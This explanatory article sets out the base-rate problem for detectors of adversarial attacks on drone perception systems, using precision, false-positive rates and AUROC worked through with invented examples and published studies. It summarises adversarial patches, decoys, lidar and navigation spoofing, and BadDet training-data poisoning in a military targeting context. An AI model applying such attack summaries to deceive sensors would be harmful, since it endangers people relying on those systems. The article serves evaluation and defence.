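# The base-rate problem when detecting rare attacks on perception systems

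## Attacks on machine perception and the terms used for alarm accuracy

The base-rate problem is that when an event is rare enough, most alarms for it are false, even if the detector seldom makes mistakes. The problem occurs in medical screening and network intrusion detection. It also affects alarms that warn of deliberate attempts to deceive a military sensor or the software behind it.

A *perception system* consists of sensors and the software that turns their data into objects, positions or tracks. The example throughout is a fleet of reconnaissance drones. Kostiv, Adamovskyi and colleagues (2025), two of whom are at Ukraine's defence ministry, describe the software for such a fleet in *Self-Supervised Real-Time Tracking of Military Vehicles in Low-FPS UAV Footage*. The drones take turns over the front line and stream video to the cloud. Their cameras often record 30 frames a second or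 more, but analysing every frame would take too much time and computing, so the software analyses about five a second. An object detector, a neural network trained on labelled pictures, draws a box around each vehicle in a frame. A tracker then links the boxes from frame to frame, so that a truck in view for a minute appears as one truck instead of 300 separate boxes. This gives intelligence officers a list of distinct vehicles they can act on.

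Many errors in this chain occur without an attack. Streaming and compression degrade the picture. The drone and the truck may move so far between two analysed frames that the boxes no longer overlap, and the tracker then loses the truck or counts it twice. The object detector also draws boxes around things that are not vehicles, and Kostiv and colleagues use tracking partly to filter those out.

Ukraine's Ministry of Defence says its automatic target detection software processes more than 100,000 drone video streams a month and finds 70% of enemy targets in real time. The figures come from its release *Ukrainian defense companies to train their own AI models*, which the defence publisher Janes dates to 10 August. The 70% figure measures how well the software finds targets, not how well it detects tampering with the video.

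### Manipulated and benign inputs

A *manipulated input* is sensor data that an adversary has altered, or a scene that an adversary has arranged, so that the perception system errs. The main kinds are these:

- A printed patch is an image placed on or near an object, with a pattern that pushes the neural network towards a wrong output.
- A painted pattern does the same across the object's own surface.
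- A decoy is a dummy, such as an inflatable tank, that the system takes for the real thing.
- Projected or injected signals add something to the sensor's data that is not in the scene, for example laser pulses that make a lidar (a laser range scanner) register a vehicle on an empty road.
- False satellite-navigation signals, usually called spoofing, give the drone a wrong position, so that a correctly recognised truck lands in the wrong place on the map.

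Some of these attacks can be very effective in laboratory tests. In *Revisiting Adversarial Perception Attacks and Defense Methods on Autonomous Driving Systems*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) digitally added patches to the car ahead in driving videos. When that car was within 20 metres, the strongest patch caused a driver-assistance model to misjudge its distance by 34 metres on average, compared with 0.3 metres for random noise. Surface patterns can also work from many angles. The National Academies' *Detection and Mitigation of Adversarial Attacks and Anomalies* (2019), the proceedings of a 2018 workshop, describes a demonstration by Anish Athalye of MIT using an object altered only in its surface texture. A model misclassified the object however he rotated it.

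Fooling one component does not always fool the system. Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, reviewed 121 papers on sensor attacks against cars, ground robots and drones, and traced how each error travels from the sensor to the vehicle's behaviour. A tracker can drop a false object that appears in a single frame. But if the object keeps reappearing, the tracker can turn these intermittent errors into a steady track, which later stages will treat as a real vehicle.

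An input is *benign* if no adversary has manipulated it, however strange, damaged or badly lit it is. A benign input that resembles an attack, such as a truck with peeling paint or a frame smeared by compression, is a *hard negative*. Hard negatives matter because perception can fail badly without an attacker, so an engineer who treated every failure as an attack would often be wrong. In Chen and colleagues' stop-sign test, random noise cut the share of signs detected to 63%, while the attack that had done the most damage in their distance test left it at 89%.

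### The attack detector and its four outcomes

The object detector and the tracker process whatever the sensor delivers, genuine or not. An *attack detector* is a separate stage that scores each input for signs of manipulation and raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold. Depending on the design, the system may then discard the suspect track, hold it back until another drone has filmed the same spot, or ask a human to look at the video. With these responses, a false alarm may remove a real tank from the map, delay a report, or waste several minutes of an operator's time, respectively.

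Suppose the fleet produces 10,000 tracks in some period and an enemy has manipulated 100 of them. The counts below are invented to illustrate the definitions.

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manipulated tracks | 90 true positives (TP) | 10 false negatives (FN) | 100 |
| Benign tracks | 198 false positives (FP) | 9,702 true negatives (TN) | 9,900 |
| Total | 288 | 9,712 | 10,000 |

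The *base rate*, π, is the share of inputs that are manipulated, here 100 in 10,000, or 1%. The *detection rate*, or true-positive rate (TPR), is the share of manipulated inputs that raise an alarm, TP/(TP + FN), here 90%. The *false-positive rate* (FPR) is the share of benign inputs that raise an alarm, FP/(FP + TN), here 2%. *Precision* is the share of alarms that are true, TP/(TP + FP), here 90 out of 288, or 31%.

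Detection rate and false-positive rate each use a single row of the table, so neither changes if the enemy manipulates more or fewer tracks. Precision uses the alarm column, which combines the rows, so it depends on the base rate as well as the detector. An alarm multiplies the prior odds of attack by the *likelihood ratio*, which is the detection rate divided by the false-positive rate. The ratio here is 45, so odds of 1 to 99 before the alarm become 45 to 99 after it, which again gives a precision of 31%.

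Choosing a threshold involves a trade-off, because a lower one catches more manipulated tracks but also flags more benign ones. A detector's *operating point* is its detection rate and false-positive rate at a given threshold. Researchers often summarize performance across all thresholds with the AUROC, which is the probability that a random manipulated input scores higher than a random benign one. The AUROC does not depend on the base rate.

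All these shares also depend on the *counting unit*, meaning what counts as one input. For example, an hour-long flight might yield 18,000 analysed frames and 40 tracks, with one patched truck in view for one minute. The base rate is then 1.7% by frame, 2.5% by track and 100% by flight. A base rate therefore needs a stated unit, as well as a place and a period.

### What "false alarm rate" has meant

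Published figures are hard to compare because authors have used the same words for different fractions. Erbacher (2022), in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity*, written at the US Army Research Laboratory, collected definitions of "false alarm rate" from papers on computer intrusion detection. He found five formulas, as well as a paper that gave no definition. Applied to the invented counts above, they come out like this:

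| What authors have called "false alarm rate" | Formula | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Share of benign inputs that raise an alarm | FP/(FP + TN) | 2% |
| Share of alarms that are false | FP/(TP + FP) | 69% |
| Share of attacks missed (false-negative rate, FNR) | FN/(TP + FN) | 10% |
| Average of FPR and FNR | (FPR + FNR)/2 | 6% |
| Sum of FPR and FNR | FPR + FNR | 12% |

Erbacher objects that the last three count missed attacks, which are not alarms. He suspects that one of these formulas began as a typing error that later authors copied. "Detection rate" is also used inconsistently. Most authors mean the true-positive rate (90% on the counts above), but he found papers that use the term for precision (31%) or for the share of benign inputs that raise no alarm (98%), and one whose wording suggests overall accuracy (98%). He describes a 2019 survey that compared the detection rates of three papers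 although each had calculated its figure differently.

He also rejects accuracy, the share of all inputs classified correctly, as a measure for this purpose. The hypothetical detector has an accuracy of 97.9%, but a detector that never raised an alarm would score 99%, because 99% of the tracks are benign.

Erbacher would abandon both "false alarm rate" and "detection rate". Dropping "false alarm rate" seems right, because a reader who meets the phrase on its own cannot know which fraction it means. Psychologists who study diagnostic reasoning do use it fairly consistently for the false-positive rate, as in *How general is the natural frequency effect?*, and so did Stefan Axelsson, whose 2000 paper brought the base-rate problem into intrusion detection. "Detection rate" is worth keeping in its most common sense. From here on, it means TP/(TP + FN), and "false-positive rate" means FP/(FP +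 TN). The share of alarms that are false is one minus precision.

A separate measure, the *false-alarm frequency*, is the number of false alarms per hour, flight or mission, which is what the people handling the alarms experience. Erbacher calculated it for a network receiving about 120 million data packets an hour. A detector that wrongly flagged 0.37% of them, a good result by published standards, would produce about 443,000 false alarms an hour. If each analyst could check 12 alarms an hour, checking them all would take nearly 37,000 analysts on every shift.

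Video has the same difficulty on a smaller scale. At five frames a second, a false-positive rate of 0.1% per frame produces 18 false alarms an hour from each stream, although many of them may come in a burst from a single unusual object, such as a tarpaulin. A rate of 0.1% per track, with 40 tracks an hour, produces one false alarm every 25 hours. False alarms also increase with the number of streams. DELTA, the Ukrainian combat system that includes the automatic target detection, carries more than 75,000 video streams a day, according to the ministry's *The DELTA combat system records more than 6,600 enemy targets hit* (2026). If the number of analysed streams rose from 100,000 a month to that volume, an attack detector with the same false-positive rate would produce about twenty times as many false alarms, provided the ministry counts streams the same way in both figures.

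### The fallacy and the arithmetic

The *base-rate fallacy* is a finding about human judgment. In *On the Psychology of Prediction*, Kahneman and Tversky (1973) told 85 people that psychologists had written short descriptions of 30 engineers and 70 lawyers, and told another 86 that there were 70 engineers and 30 lawyers. Everyone then read the same five descriptions and estimated the chance that each man was an engineer. The estimates averaged 50% in the group told there were few engineers and 55% in the other. By Bayes' rule, a description that justifies 50% in the first group justifies about 84% in the second, so the averages should have been much further apart. When asked about a man they knew nothing about, people correctly answered 30% and 70%. But when they read a description written to contain no clue to the man's profession, both groups gave a median estimate of 50%.

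Bar-Hillel (1977), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy in Probability Judgments*, studied the effect for the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency, because military decisions rely heavily on intuitive judgment. Her main example is a problem devised by Kahneman and Tversky. In a city where 85% of cabs are Blue and 15% are Green, a witness to a night-time accident says the cab was Green. In tests, the witness identifies each colour correctly 80% of the time. Of every 100 cabs, the witness would correctly call 12 of the 15 Green ones green and mistakenly call 17 of the 85 Blue ones green. The chance that the cab was Green is therefore 12 in 29, or 41%. The most common answer was 80%, the witness's own reliability, and only about a tenth of her subjects gave an answer near 41%.

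Bar-Hillel ruled out misreading and the order of the facts as reasons why people neglect the base rate. She argues that people rank information by how relevant it seems, then rely on the most relevant item and neglect the rest. The witness's report is about a particular cab, whereas the proportion of Blue cabs seems to be about the city. She found that people do use a base rate when they can see it as a cause of the outcome. An alarm on a particular track seems relevant for the same reason as the witness's report, although her subjects were mostly university applicants and none were monitoring drone feeds.

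Psychologists still disagree about how far the finding of base-rate neglect extends. Gigerenzer (1991) doubted that such answers are really errors, and Kopp (2025) points out that researchers have often looked for base-rate neglect in realistic stories like the cab problem, where the eyewitness seems convincing. People do better with whole-number counts than with percentages, a result that *Explaining success in Bayesian reasoning with the adaptive toolbox and expertise* counts among the best-tested in the field. Professional training doesn't reliably prevent mistakes. Hefter, Hinkel and Hinkel (2026), in *Clinical expertise and cognitive reflection predict fewer misconceptions in Bayesian diagnostic reasoning*, gave 30 physicians and 56 students eight medical problems, all in percentages. Between 65% and 93% of answers were wrong, depending on the problem, and the physicians did not score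 significantly better than the students on a measure that combined correctness with confidence. Senior physicians outscored junior ones, but the groups had only 19 and 11 people, so the result is only suggestive.

Understanding base rates does not reduce the number of false alarms. Hefter and colleagues cite an example from Germany's public health institute, a rapid coronavirus test with a detection rate of 80% and a false-positive rate of 2%. When 10% of the people tested are infected, 81.6% of positive results are true. When 5 in 10,000 are infected, only 2% are true. A doctor who knows Bayes' rule gets as many false positives as one who doesn't, and differs only in how much she trusts them. Similarly, training could teach a drone operator that each alarm in the invented example has a 31% chance of being real, but the operator would still have 198 false alarms to deal with.

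## Why rare attacks make most alarms false

In the invented table of 10,000 tracks, 1% of the tracks were manipulated. The detector wrongly flagged only 2% of the benign tracks, but 69% of its alarms were false. Bayes' theorem can be used to calculate what share of the same detector's alarms would be false at any other base rate.

### Precision from Bayes' theorem

Suppose a detector examines N inputs, of which a share π are manipulated. It raises TPR × π × N true alarms. The other (1 − π) × N inputs are benign, and they set off FPR × (1 − π) × N false alarms. N appears in both counts, so it cancels out of the precision:

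precision = TPR·π / [TPR·π + FPR·(1 − π)]

Dividing the true alarms by the false ones, instead of by all alarms, gives the theorem in its odds form:

precision / (1 − precision) = [π / (1 − π)] × [TPR / FPR]

The left side is the posterior odds, or the odds that an alarm is true. The detector in the table has a likelihood ratio of 45, so at a base rate of 1 in 10,000 the odds are 45 to 9,999, and fewer than one alarm in 200 is true.

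When attacks are rare, the prior odds nearly equal the base rate. Even a detector that finds every attack will therefore produce more true alarms than false ones only if its false-positive rate is below roughly the base rate. In a critique of intrusion-detection tests run for DARPA, the US defence research agency, McHugh (2000) gives the example of a detector that finds every intrusion and wrongly flags 0.1% of everything else. If one input in 50,000 is an intrusion, a million inputs produce 20 true alarms and about 1,000 false ones.

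If attacks become ten times rarer, the false-positive rate has to fall about tenfold to keep precision the same. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) gives an example with 100,000 hypothetical interactions and a defence that stops 90% of attacks. If 1% of the interactions are attacks and the defence wrongly interferes with 1% of the honest ones, 47.6% of its interventions are justified. If only 0.1% are attacks, it can wrongly interfere with no more than about 0.1% of honest interactions to keep the same precision.

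### Axelsson's calculation

Stefan Axelsson applied this arithmetic to computer security in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (1999), and at greater length in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000). He imagined a small installation with a few tens of workstations, a few servers and a couple of dozen users. It logs about 1,000,000 audit records a day, each noting an action on a machine. He assumed two attempted intrusions a day, each affecting ten records, an average he estimated from an earlier study of intrusions on Sun computers. About 20 of the million daily records therefore involve an intrusion, a base rate of 2 in 100,000.

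He then treated every ten records as one event, so the detector makes 100,000 decisions a day and two of the events are intrusions.

| Detection rate | False-positive rate | True alarms a day | False alarms a day | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 in 100,000 | 2 | 1 | 66% |
| 70% | 1 in 100,000 | 1.4 | 1 | 58% |
| 100% | 1 in 1,000 | 2 | 100 | 2% |

Axelsson argued that even with a false-positive rate of 1 in 1,000, the installation's one security officer wouldn't bother to check a hundred alarms a day, though it might just be possible. This was a judgment about how people behave. He based it on studies of power stations, paper mills and ships because he knew of no experiments on computer security staff.

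Axelsson set a requirement of a 70% detection rate with one false alarm per 100,000 events, and compared published test results with it. Several detectors had false-positive rates ten to a thousand times too high, including every one he could find that works by flagging unusual behaviour. Only about one in ten to one in a thousand of their alarms would be real. A few detectors came close to the requirement, among them the best performer in the DARPA tests. He doubted how far that result would generalise, because detection rates in those tests fell sharply on unfamiliar attacks, and he suspected that false alarms had stayed low only because the harmless background traffic had not changed between training and testing.

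Axelsson called his probabilities "subjective" because he had no measurements of how often intrusions occur. He acknowledged that his model had only one kind of intrusion, whereas real ones differ in how easy they are to detect. He used the ten-record event for convenience, and thought a better study would use different units for different detectors and attacks. He also wrote that proving detectors could never meet the requirement would take as much work as proving that they could. The 66%, 58% and 2% figures therefore depend on his assumptions, but the formula still applies if those assumptions change.

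Others have since encountered the problem in practice. *Living-off-the-Land Abuse Detection Using Natural Language Processing and Supervised Learning* (2022) describes a detector for malicious commands that use a computer's own legitimate programs. When the developers tested it for false positives, they found far more than they expected and later traced the excess to the base rate. They advised against pushing the false-positive rate much lower because they feared missing real attacks, and preferred to have analysts review the alarms. *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (2020) reports a survey of security-paper authors in which 77% of the 49 respondents agreed that the base-rate fallacy is frequent in the field's papers. Only 36% of those approached replied, so the figure is rough.

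### Why false positives set the limit

In the odds form, doubling the detection rate and halving the false-positive rate have the same effect on the odds that an alarm is real, but the false-positive rate usually has more room to improve. Raising the detection rate from 70% to 100% multiplies the odds by only 1.43, while cutting the false-positive rate from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100,000 multiplies them by 100.

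*VoteAlign* (Wan and Yang, 2026) tested detectors that look for tiny pixel changes designed to mislead CLIP, a model that recognises images by matching them to text. The paper's own detector found 99.97% of successful attacks and raised 27 false alarms on 100,000 normal images. The best competitor found 95.56% and raised 89. If one image in 10,000 were manipulated, most alarms from either detector would be false, with precisions of 27% and 10%. Almost all of the gain comes from raising fewer false alarms. The competitor's precision would rise to 26% if it raised only 27 false alarms, but would stay at 10% if it only matched the better detection rate.

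Wan and Yang also explain that very low false-positive rates are hard to reach because the threshold then depends on the few benign images with the highest scores. If one of these images scores higher than a real attack, any threshold high enough to prevent the false alarm also misses the attack, however well the detector separates typical images. They add a second classifier that must confirm each alarm. In repeated trials, it removed 62% of the false alarms and lost very few detections.

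Combining detectors can also increase the share of alarms that are false. In *Fusion Under Component Failure* (2026), a study of software that detects AI-generated images, an ensemble had a false-positive rate 9.4 times that of a single detector. If 1% of images were synthetic, 57% of the single detector's alarms would be true, but only 13% of the ensemble's.

Missed attacks hardly affect how much we can trust the absence of an alarm. In Axelsson's installation, an event that raises no alarm is harmless at least 99.998% of the time, even if the detector misses every intrusion. Missed attacks still do damage, so precision is a poor target by itself. Cárdenas, Baras and Seamon (2006), in *A Framework for the Evaluation of Intrusion Detection Systems*, point out that precision is highest when the false-positive rate approaches zero, even if the detection rate approaches zero with it. They propose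 plotting the detection rate against precision, with a separate curve for each plausible base rate.

Their worked example uses a detector from the 1998 DARPA tests, where 6.52 events in 100,000 were attacks. They use a criterion from information theory to choose an operating point with a detection rate of 67% and a false-positive rate of 0.028%. Most engineers would accept both rates, but at that base rate they give a precision of about 14%.

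### How counting packets drives Erbacher's staffing figure

Erbacher based his estimate of nearly 37,000 analysts on every shift on a count of packets, without using a base rate. He got the count by dividing 2.5 terabytes of incoming data a day, a published figure from 2011, by an average packet size of 871 bytes. With four shifts to fill, the network would need about 147,000 staff.

The result depends heavily on counting by packet. A single download may take thousands of packets, so a detector that judged whole connections would make far fewer decisions. If a connection averaged 100 packets (an invented figure) and the detector wrongly flagged 0.37% of connections, there would be about 4,400 false alarms an hour instead of 443,000. That is still too many, with enough work for 370 analysts. Erbacher accepts that data counted by session are "less problematic". He also cites a survey in which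 37% of security executives at large companies reported more than 10,000 alerts a month, or about 14 an hour. His calculation is best read as a reason why nobody could run such a detector packet by packet, not as an estimate of how many analysts a company would employ.

Axelsson's critics had raised a similar objection. They argued that if software first discards the kinds of traffic that cannot carry an attack, the detector has far fewer cases to judge, so a higher false-positive rate is tolerable. McHugh did not entirely reject this. DARPA had set a false-alarm goal of 0.1%, and he thought it was up to the agency to specify the denominator.

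### The drone fleet

The formula applies to any kind of input, including drone video. Suppose the fleet produces 100,000 tracks in a week and the enemy has manipulated ten of them. The attack detector has a detection rate of 95% and a false-positive rate of 1%, both better than those of the detector in the earlier table. On average, it raises 9.5 true alarms and about 1,000 false ones, so its precision is 0.9%.

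At Erbacher's rate of 12 checks an hour, checking all of these alarms would take about 84 hours, roughly a working week for two people. So it would be feasible to check every alarm from the fleet, unlike in his imaginary network, but 99 checks in 100 would find nothing.

The highest false-positive rate that still achieves a target precision p comes from the odds form. The posterior odds have to be at least p/(1 − p):

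[π / (1 − π)] × [TPR / FPR] ≥ p / (1 − p)

Solving for the false-positive rate gives:

FPR ≤ TPR·π·(1 − p) / [(1 − π)·p]

For the fleet, π is 0.0001 and the detection rate is 0.95. A precision of 50% requires a false-positive rate of at most 0.0095%, or about 1 in 10,500. A precision of 90% requires at most 0.00106%, or 1 in 95,000, which allows one false alarm a week. The assumed detector's false-positive rate would have to fall by a factor of about 105 to reach the first target and 950 to reach the second.

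The table repeats the calculation for other base rates, with the same 100,000 tracks and the same detector.

| Base rate | True alarms | False alarms | Precision | Highest FPR for 50% precision | Highest FPR for 90% precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 9.5 | 1,000 | 0.9% | 0.0095% | 0.0011% |
| 0.1% | 95 | 999 | 8.7% | 0.095% | 0.011% |
| 1% | 950 | 990 | 49% | 0.96% | 0.11% |
| 10% | 9,500 | 900 | 91% | 10.6% | 1.2% |
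| 40% | 38,000 | 600 | 98% | 63% | 7.0% |

If 40% of tracks were attacks, the detector could wrongly flag 7% of benign tracks and nine in ten of its alarms would still be true. Erbacher mentions a test dataset for intrusion detectors in which 40% of the examples are attacks. On data like that, an engineer would measure 98% precision for a detector whose precision in the fleet is 0.9%. Some real attacks, such as false navigation signals near a front line, may also be this common, and the argument about rare attacks doesn't apply to them.

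Wan and Yang's detector gives an idea of how far current research is from the top row. Its false-positive rate of 0.027% is much lower than the 1% assumed for the fleet, but still nearly three times too high for a precision of 50% and about 24 times too high for 90%. The rate was also measured on still photographs, not compressed video from a moving drone, and the attacks in the test were designed to fool CLIP but not to evade the detector.

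### Frames, tracks and flights

Computer records are often related, as Axelsson's ten records per intrusion were. Video frames are related much more closely, because each frame shows almost the same scene as the next. Motro and Ghosh (2019) studied this in software for self-driving cars in *Vehicular Multi-Object Tracking with Persistent Detector Failures*. Trackers are usually designed on the assumption that an object detector's errors are independent over time, but a detector that fails on an object tends to keep failing as long as the view stays the same.

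In one of their examples, the detector loses a car for three time steps and then finds it again. If each miss were independent and had a 5% probability, the chance that the car exists would be only 11% after the third miss. If misses tend to persist, the chance is 87.5%. Their evidence concerns object detectors, but an attack detector processing the same frames is likely to behave similarly, flagging an odd tarpaulin repeatedly or not at all.

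This makes it hard to convert a false-positive rate per frame into one per track. Suppose the rate is 0.1% per frame, a track lasts 300 frames, and one suspicious frame is enough to raise an alarm on the whole track. If errors were independent, the chance of at least one false alarm on a benign track would be 1 − (1 − 0.001)^300, or 26%. If each benign object triggered false positives in either every frame or none, the chance would be 0.1%. Over the fleet's 100,000 tracks, the first case would produce 26,000 false alarms a week and the second would produce 100. The actual number must lie somewhere in between, but the per-frame rate alone is not enough to calculate it.

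The base rate also depends on the unit being counted. Suppose the fleet's 100,000 tracks come from 2,500 flights of 40 tracks each, and the ten manipulated tracks are all on different flights. The base rate by flight is then 0.4%, 40 times the rate by track. But each flight has 40 chances of a false alarm, so if errors on different tracks are independent, 33% of the flights without an attack will have at least one. The detection rate by flight is about 97%, so the likelihood ratio drops from 95 by track to 2.9 by flight. Precision by flight is 1.2%, only slightly higher than the 0.9% by track.

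Mixing units can hide this. Someone who combined the base rate by flight (0.4%) with the false-positive rate by track (1%) would calculate a precision of 28%. Published measures sometimes mix units too. *Street Scene* (2019), a benchmark for spotting unusual events in video, counts detections by track, and a track counts as detected if the software marks at least a tenth of its regions. Its false-positive rate, however, is the number of falsely marked regions per frame. That figure can exceed 1, so it isn't a proportion, and dividing the detection rate by it does not give a likelihood ratio. It is more useful as a false-alarm frequency.

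In test sets for edited video, the base rate also depends on the unit being classified. *AV-FABLE* (Huang, Au and colleagues, 2026) pairs 16,650 manipulated videos with unedited versions, so half of its videos are manipulated. But the edits cover only 9.45% of the median manipulated video, so the base rate would be much lower for a detector that classified each second of footage separately.

McHugh argues that the unit to count should be whatever body of data the detector examines before it decides, such as a packet for one system and a session for another. *Quantifiable & Comparable Evaluations of Cyber Defensive Capabilities* (2019) recommends counting by network address and merging all alerts about the same one, because the analyst wants to know which machine is in trouble. It also points out that normal data usually outnumber attack data by orders of magnitude, so almost any detector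 can show a very low false-positive rate. For the drone fleet, counting by vehicle seems better for calculating precision, since officers act on vehicles, not frames. McHugh's unit is still the right one for testing the detector itself, provided the tester also reports how errors cluster within a track.

False-alarm frequency avoids the choice of unit, but it means little without the data rate. McHugh traced the practice of plotting false alarms per unit of time to 1970s software for detecting particular words in speech. A military customer believed that a listener could cope with alarms up to a certain average rate. McHugh objected that anyone could change the figure by playing the same data faster or slower. For drones, the figure therefore needs to be accompanied by the number of streams and the number of tracks per hour in each.

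### Attackers who choose their moment

Attackers can respond to a detector by attacking less often, whereas a disease does not become rarer because doctors can test for it. Cárdenas and colleagues model intruders who control how often they attack and can also craft harmless inputs that set off alarms. An intruder who wants to minimize precision should attack as rarely as the model allows, while one who wants to cause the greatest total loss should usually attack as often as possible. An enemy facing the drone fleet could also set off false alarms by painting odd but harmless patterns on ordinary lorries until the operators ignored the alarms.

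Attackers can also concentrate their attacks. Suppose that all ten manipulated tracks appear during a two-hour assault in which the drones record 500 tracks. The base rate in those two hours is 2%, and 66% of the alarms are true. The rest of the week produces 995 false alarms and no true ones. The weekly precision is still 0.9%, but that figure describes neither period well. An officer who knows that an assault has begun has good reason to take an alarm more seriously than the weekly figure suggests. An enemy who strikes on a quiet day benefits because officers expect alarms to be false. Axelsson mentions long-standing advice in security circles to tamper with an electronic alarm during normal working hours, when the guards are used to false alarms.

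The greatest difference from computer networks may be the time available to check an alarm. The security firm Mandiant reported in *M-Trends 2026* that the median intruder it investigated in 2025 had been inside a network for 14 days before anyone noticed. An analyst who takes a day to work through a backlog of alarms will often still catch such an intruder. A truck may be in the drone's view for only one minute, but at 12 checks an hour, each check takes five minutes. The delay does little harm if the truck is parked and the officers only need an accurate map by evening. If they need to act while the truck is still in view, the system has to respond by itself. At the rates assumed here, a system that automatically discarded every suspect track would remove about 1,000 benign tracks a week along with nine or ten manipulated ones.

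## What laboratory tests on balanced data show

The drone fleet in the earlier example needs a detector with a false-positive rate of about 1 in 10,500 for half of its alarms to be true. Many laboratory tests can't show whether a detector comes close to that rate. Their test sets often contain only a few hundred or a few thousand images, about half of them manipulated, and researchers tend to summarise the results in a single number that leaves out the false-positive rate.

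### ROC curves and AUROC

The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the detection rate against the false-positive rate at every threshold. To draw it, a tester starts with the threshold above the highest score and lowers it past one input at a time. Passing a manipulated input moves the curve up, and passing a benign one moves it to the right. The area under the ROC curve (AUROC) is 1 for a perfect detector, whose curve goes straight up and then straight across. Random scores give a diagonal line and an AUROC of 0.5.

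Suppose two manipulated images score 0.9 and 0.6, and three benign images score 0.7, 0.4 and 0.2. Of the six pairs of a manipulated and a benign image, the manipulated one scores higher in five, so the AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83. With a threshold of 0.5, both manipulated images and one benign image raise an alarm, so the precision is 67%. Now suppose there are 100 copies of each benign image. The AUROC is still 0.83, because the manipulated image scores higher in 500 of 600 pairs, and the false-positive rate is still one in three. But there are now 100 false alarms and two true ones, so the precision falls to 2%.

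AUROC also covers many thresholds that nobody would use when attacks are rare. The part of the curve with a false-positive rate below 1% takes up a hundredth of the graph's width. A detector that found no attacks at those rates could still have an AUROC of 0.99.

### AutoDetect and images of military vehicles

*AutoDetect* (Liezenga, Wijnja and colleagues, 2025) describes a patch detector developed at TNO, a Dutch research organisation. The detector uses an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses an image and then rebuilds it. The network learned from ordinary photographs, so it tends to rebuild an unfamiliar patch badly. The detector measures the average error in every 25-by-25-pixel square and scores the image by the square with the highest average error.

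The team collected 1,456 public images of civilian cars, military trucks and tanks. They tested AutoDetect twice on each image in the test set, once clean and once with a patch added digitally at a random position, so half of the inputs were manipulated. AutoDetect's AUROC was 0.941, compared with 0.902 for the best alternative they tried on these images.

Testing each image with and without the patch keeps the scene the same, so any difference in score comes from the patch. *OOD-RL-Bench* (Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, 2026) uses a similar comparison for software agents that learn by trial and error, matching scores after a disturbance with scores from an undisturbed run at the same time steps. Such designs are good for comparing detectors, but the share of attacks in them cannot be used to estimate the share in the field.

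AutoDetect is meant to screen training data, not live video. The attack it looks for, called BadDet, adds a patch to some training images and changes their labels, for example to "military truck". An object detector trained on these images may mistake other patched objects for military trucks. Liezenga and colleagues found that the attack needed a lot of poisoned data. When they poisoned 20% of the images, it succeeded at most 10% of the time. At 40%, it succeeded up to 52% of the time, but the object detector also became much worse on clean images, which its developers would probably notice.

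A training set that this attack could seriously harm would therefore contain 20% to 40% poisoned images, which is fairly close to the 50% in the test. The developer's decision is also easier than a drone operator's, because the developer first has to decide whether the dataset as a whole is suspect. A screening tool that catches 71% of patched images and wrongly flags 5% of clean ones would flag about 73 images in a clean set of 1,456, and about 361 if 30% of the set were poisoned. The developer would easily notice the difference, and 86% of the alarms in the poisoned set would be correct.

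### What 0.941 would mean on live imagery

Liezenga and colleagues point out that an enemy might fix a physical patch to a tank. How a detector with the same AUROC would perform on live imagery depends on the operating point, which they don't give for the military images. They chose AUROC because the best threshold depends on the user, but they acknowledge that AUROC may not reflect real-world performance. On VOC2007, a set of everyday photographs, they report an accuracy of 95% at a particular threshold. With equal numbers of clean and patched images, this means that the miss rate and the false-positive rate add up to 10%. At a base rate of 1 in 100, precision would be 100% if all the errors were missed patches, but only 9% if they were all false alarms.

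A rough estimate is possible by assuming that clean and patched images have normally distributed scores with the same spread. The AUROC then determines the distance *d* between the two averages, in standard deviations:

AUROC = Φ(d/√2)

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For an AUROC of 0.941, *d* is 2.21. A threshold *z* standard deviations above the clean average gives a false-positive rate of 1 − Φ(*z*) and a detection rate of Φ(*d* − *z*).

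| False-positive rate | Detection rate | Precision, half manipulated | Precision, 1 in 100 | Precision, 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17.6% | 90% | 84% | 4.9% | 0.5% |
| 5% | 71% | 93% | 13% | 1.4% |
| 1% | 45% | 98% | 31% | 4.3% |
| 0.1% | 19% | 99.5% | 66% | 16% |

Every row in the table looks good on balanced data. But if one image in 1,000 is manipulated, five in six alarms are false even at the strictest threshold, which also misses four patches in five.

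Real scores may not follow this model. *Fusion Under Component Failure* gives the AUROC and an operating point for six detectors of AI-generated images. Given each false-positive rate, the model predicts four of the six detection rates to within half a percentage point. Its prediction for the fifth is three points too low. For the sixth, which had a false-positive rate of only 1.2%, it predicts 40%, but the measured rate was 50%. The lower rows of the table are therefore less certain than the upper ones. In principle, an AUROC of 0.941 could come from a detector that scored 88% of patched images above every clean image and scored the rest at random. That detector could work very well on live imagery, but the AUROC alone is not enough to tell it from one that would be useless.

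The estimate also assumes that live images would be as easy as the test images. Most of the test images show vehicles from the ground rather than the air, and nobody has yet shown that AutoDetect finds printed patches as well as digital ones.

### Other detectors of patches and false lidar data

*SpaNN* (Byrd Victorica, Dán and Sandberg, 2025) detects patched images by measuring how strongly the first layer of the object detector responds to each part of the image. It keeps only the responses above a cutoff, groups them into clusters, and repeats this for 20 cutoffs. As the cutoff rises, the clusters change differently in patched and clean images, and a small neural network learns to recognise the difference.

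One test of SpaNN used 288 photographs of people and a patch that was not in the training data. An attack counted as effective if the patch substantially changed what the object detector found. For effective attacks with one patch, SpaNN's accuracy was 90.15%, compared with 87.88% for Themis, an earlier attack detector. These figures are consistent with a test on 66 clean and 66 patched images in which SpaNN classified 119 correctly and Themis 116, which would be a lead of only three images. On a larger set of photographs, SpaNN's lead was wider, at 86% to 80%.

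Byrd Victorica and colleagues plot false-positive rates in their ROC curves, but their main table gives only accuracy. SpaNN's 13 errors would mean a false-positive rate of zero if they were all missed patches, or 20% if they were all false alarms. In the second case, precision at a base rate of 1 in 100 would be 5%. Even one false alarm in 66 clean images is a rate of 1.5%, so a test this small can't show whether a detector could reach 1 in 10,500. Wan and Yang's test on 100,000 normal images is much more informative about that.

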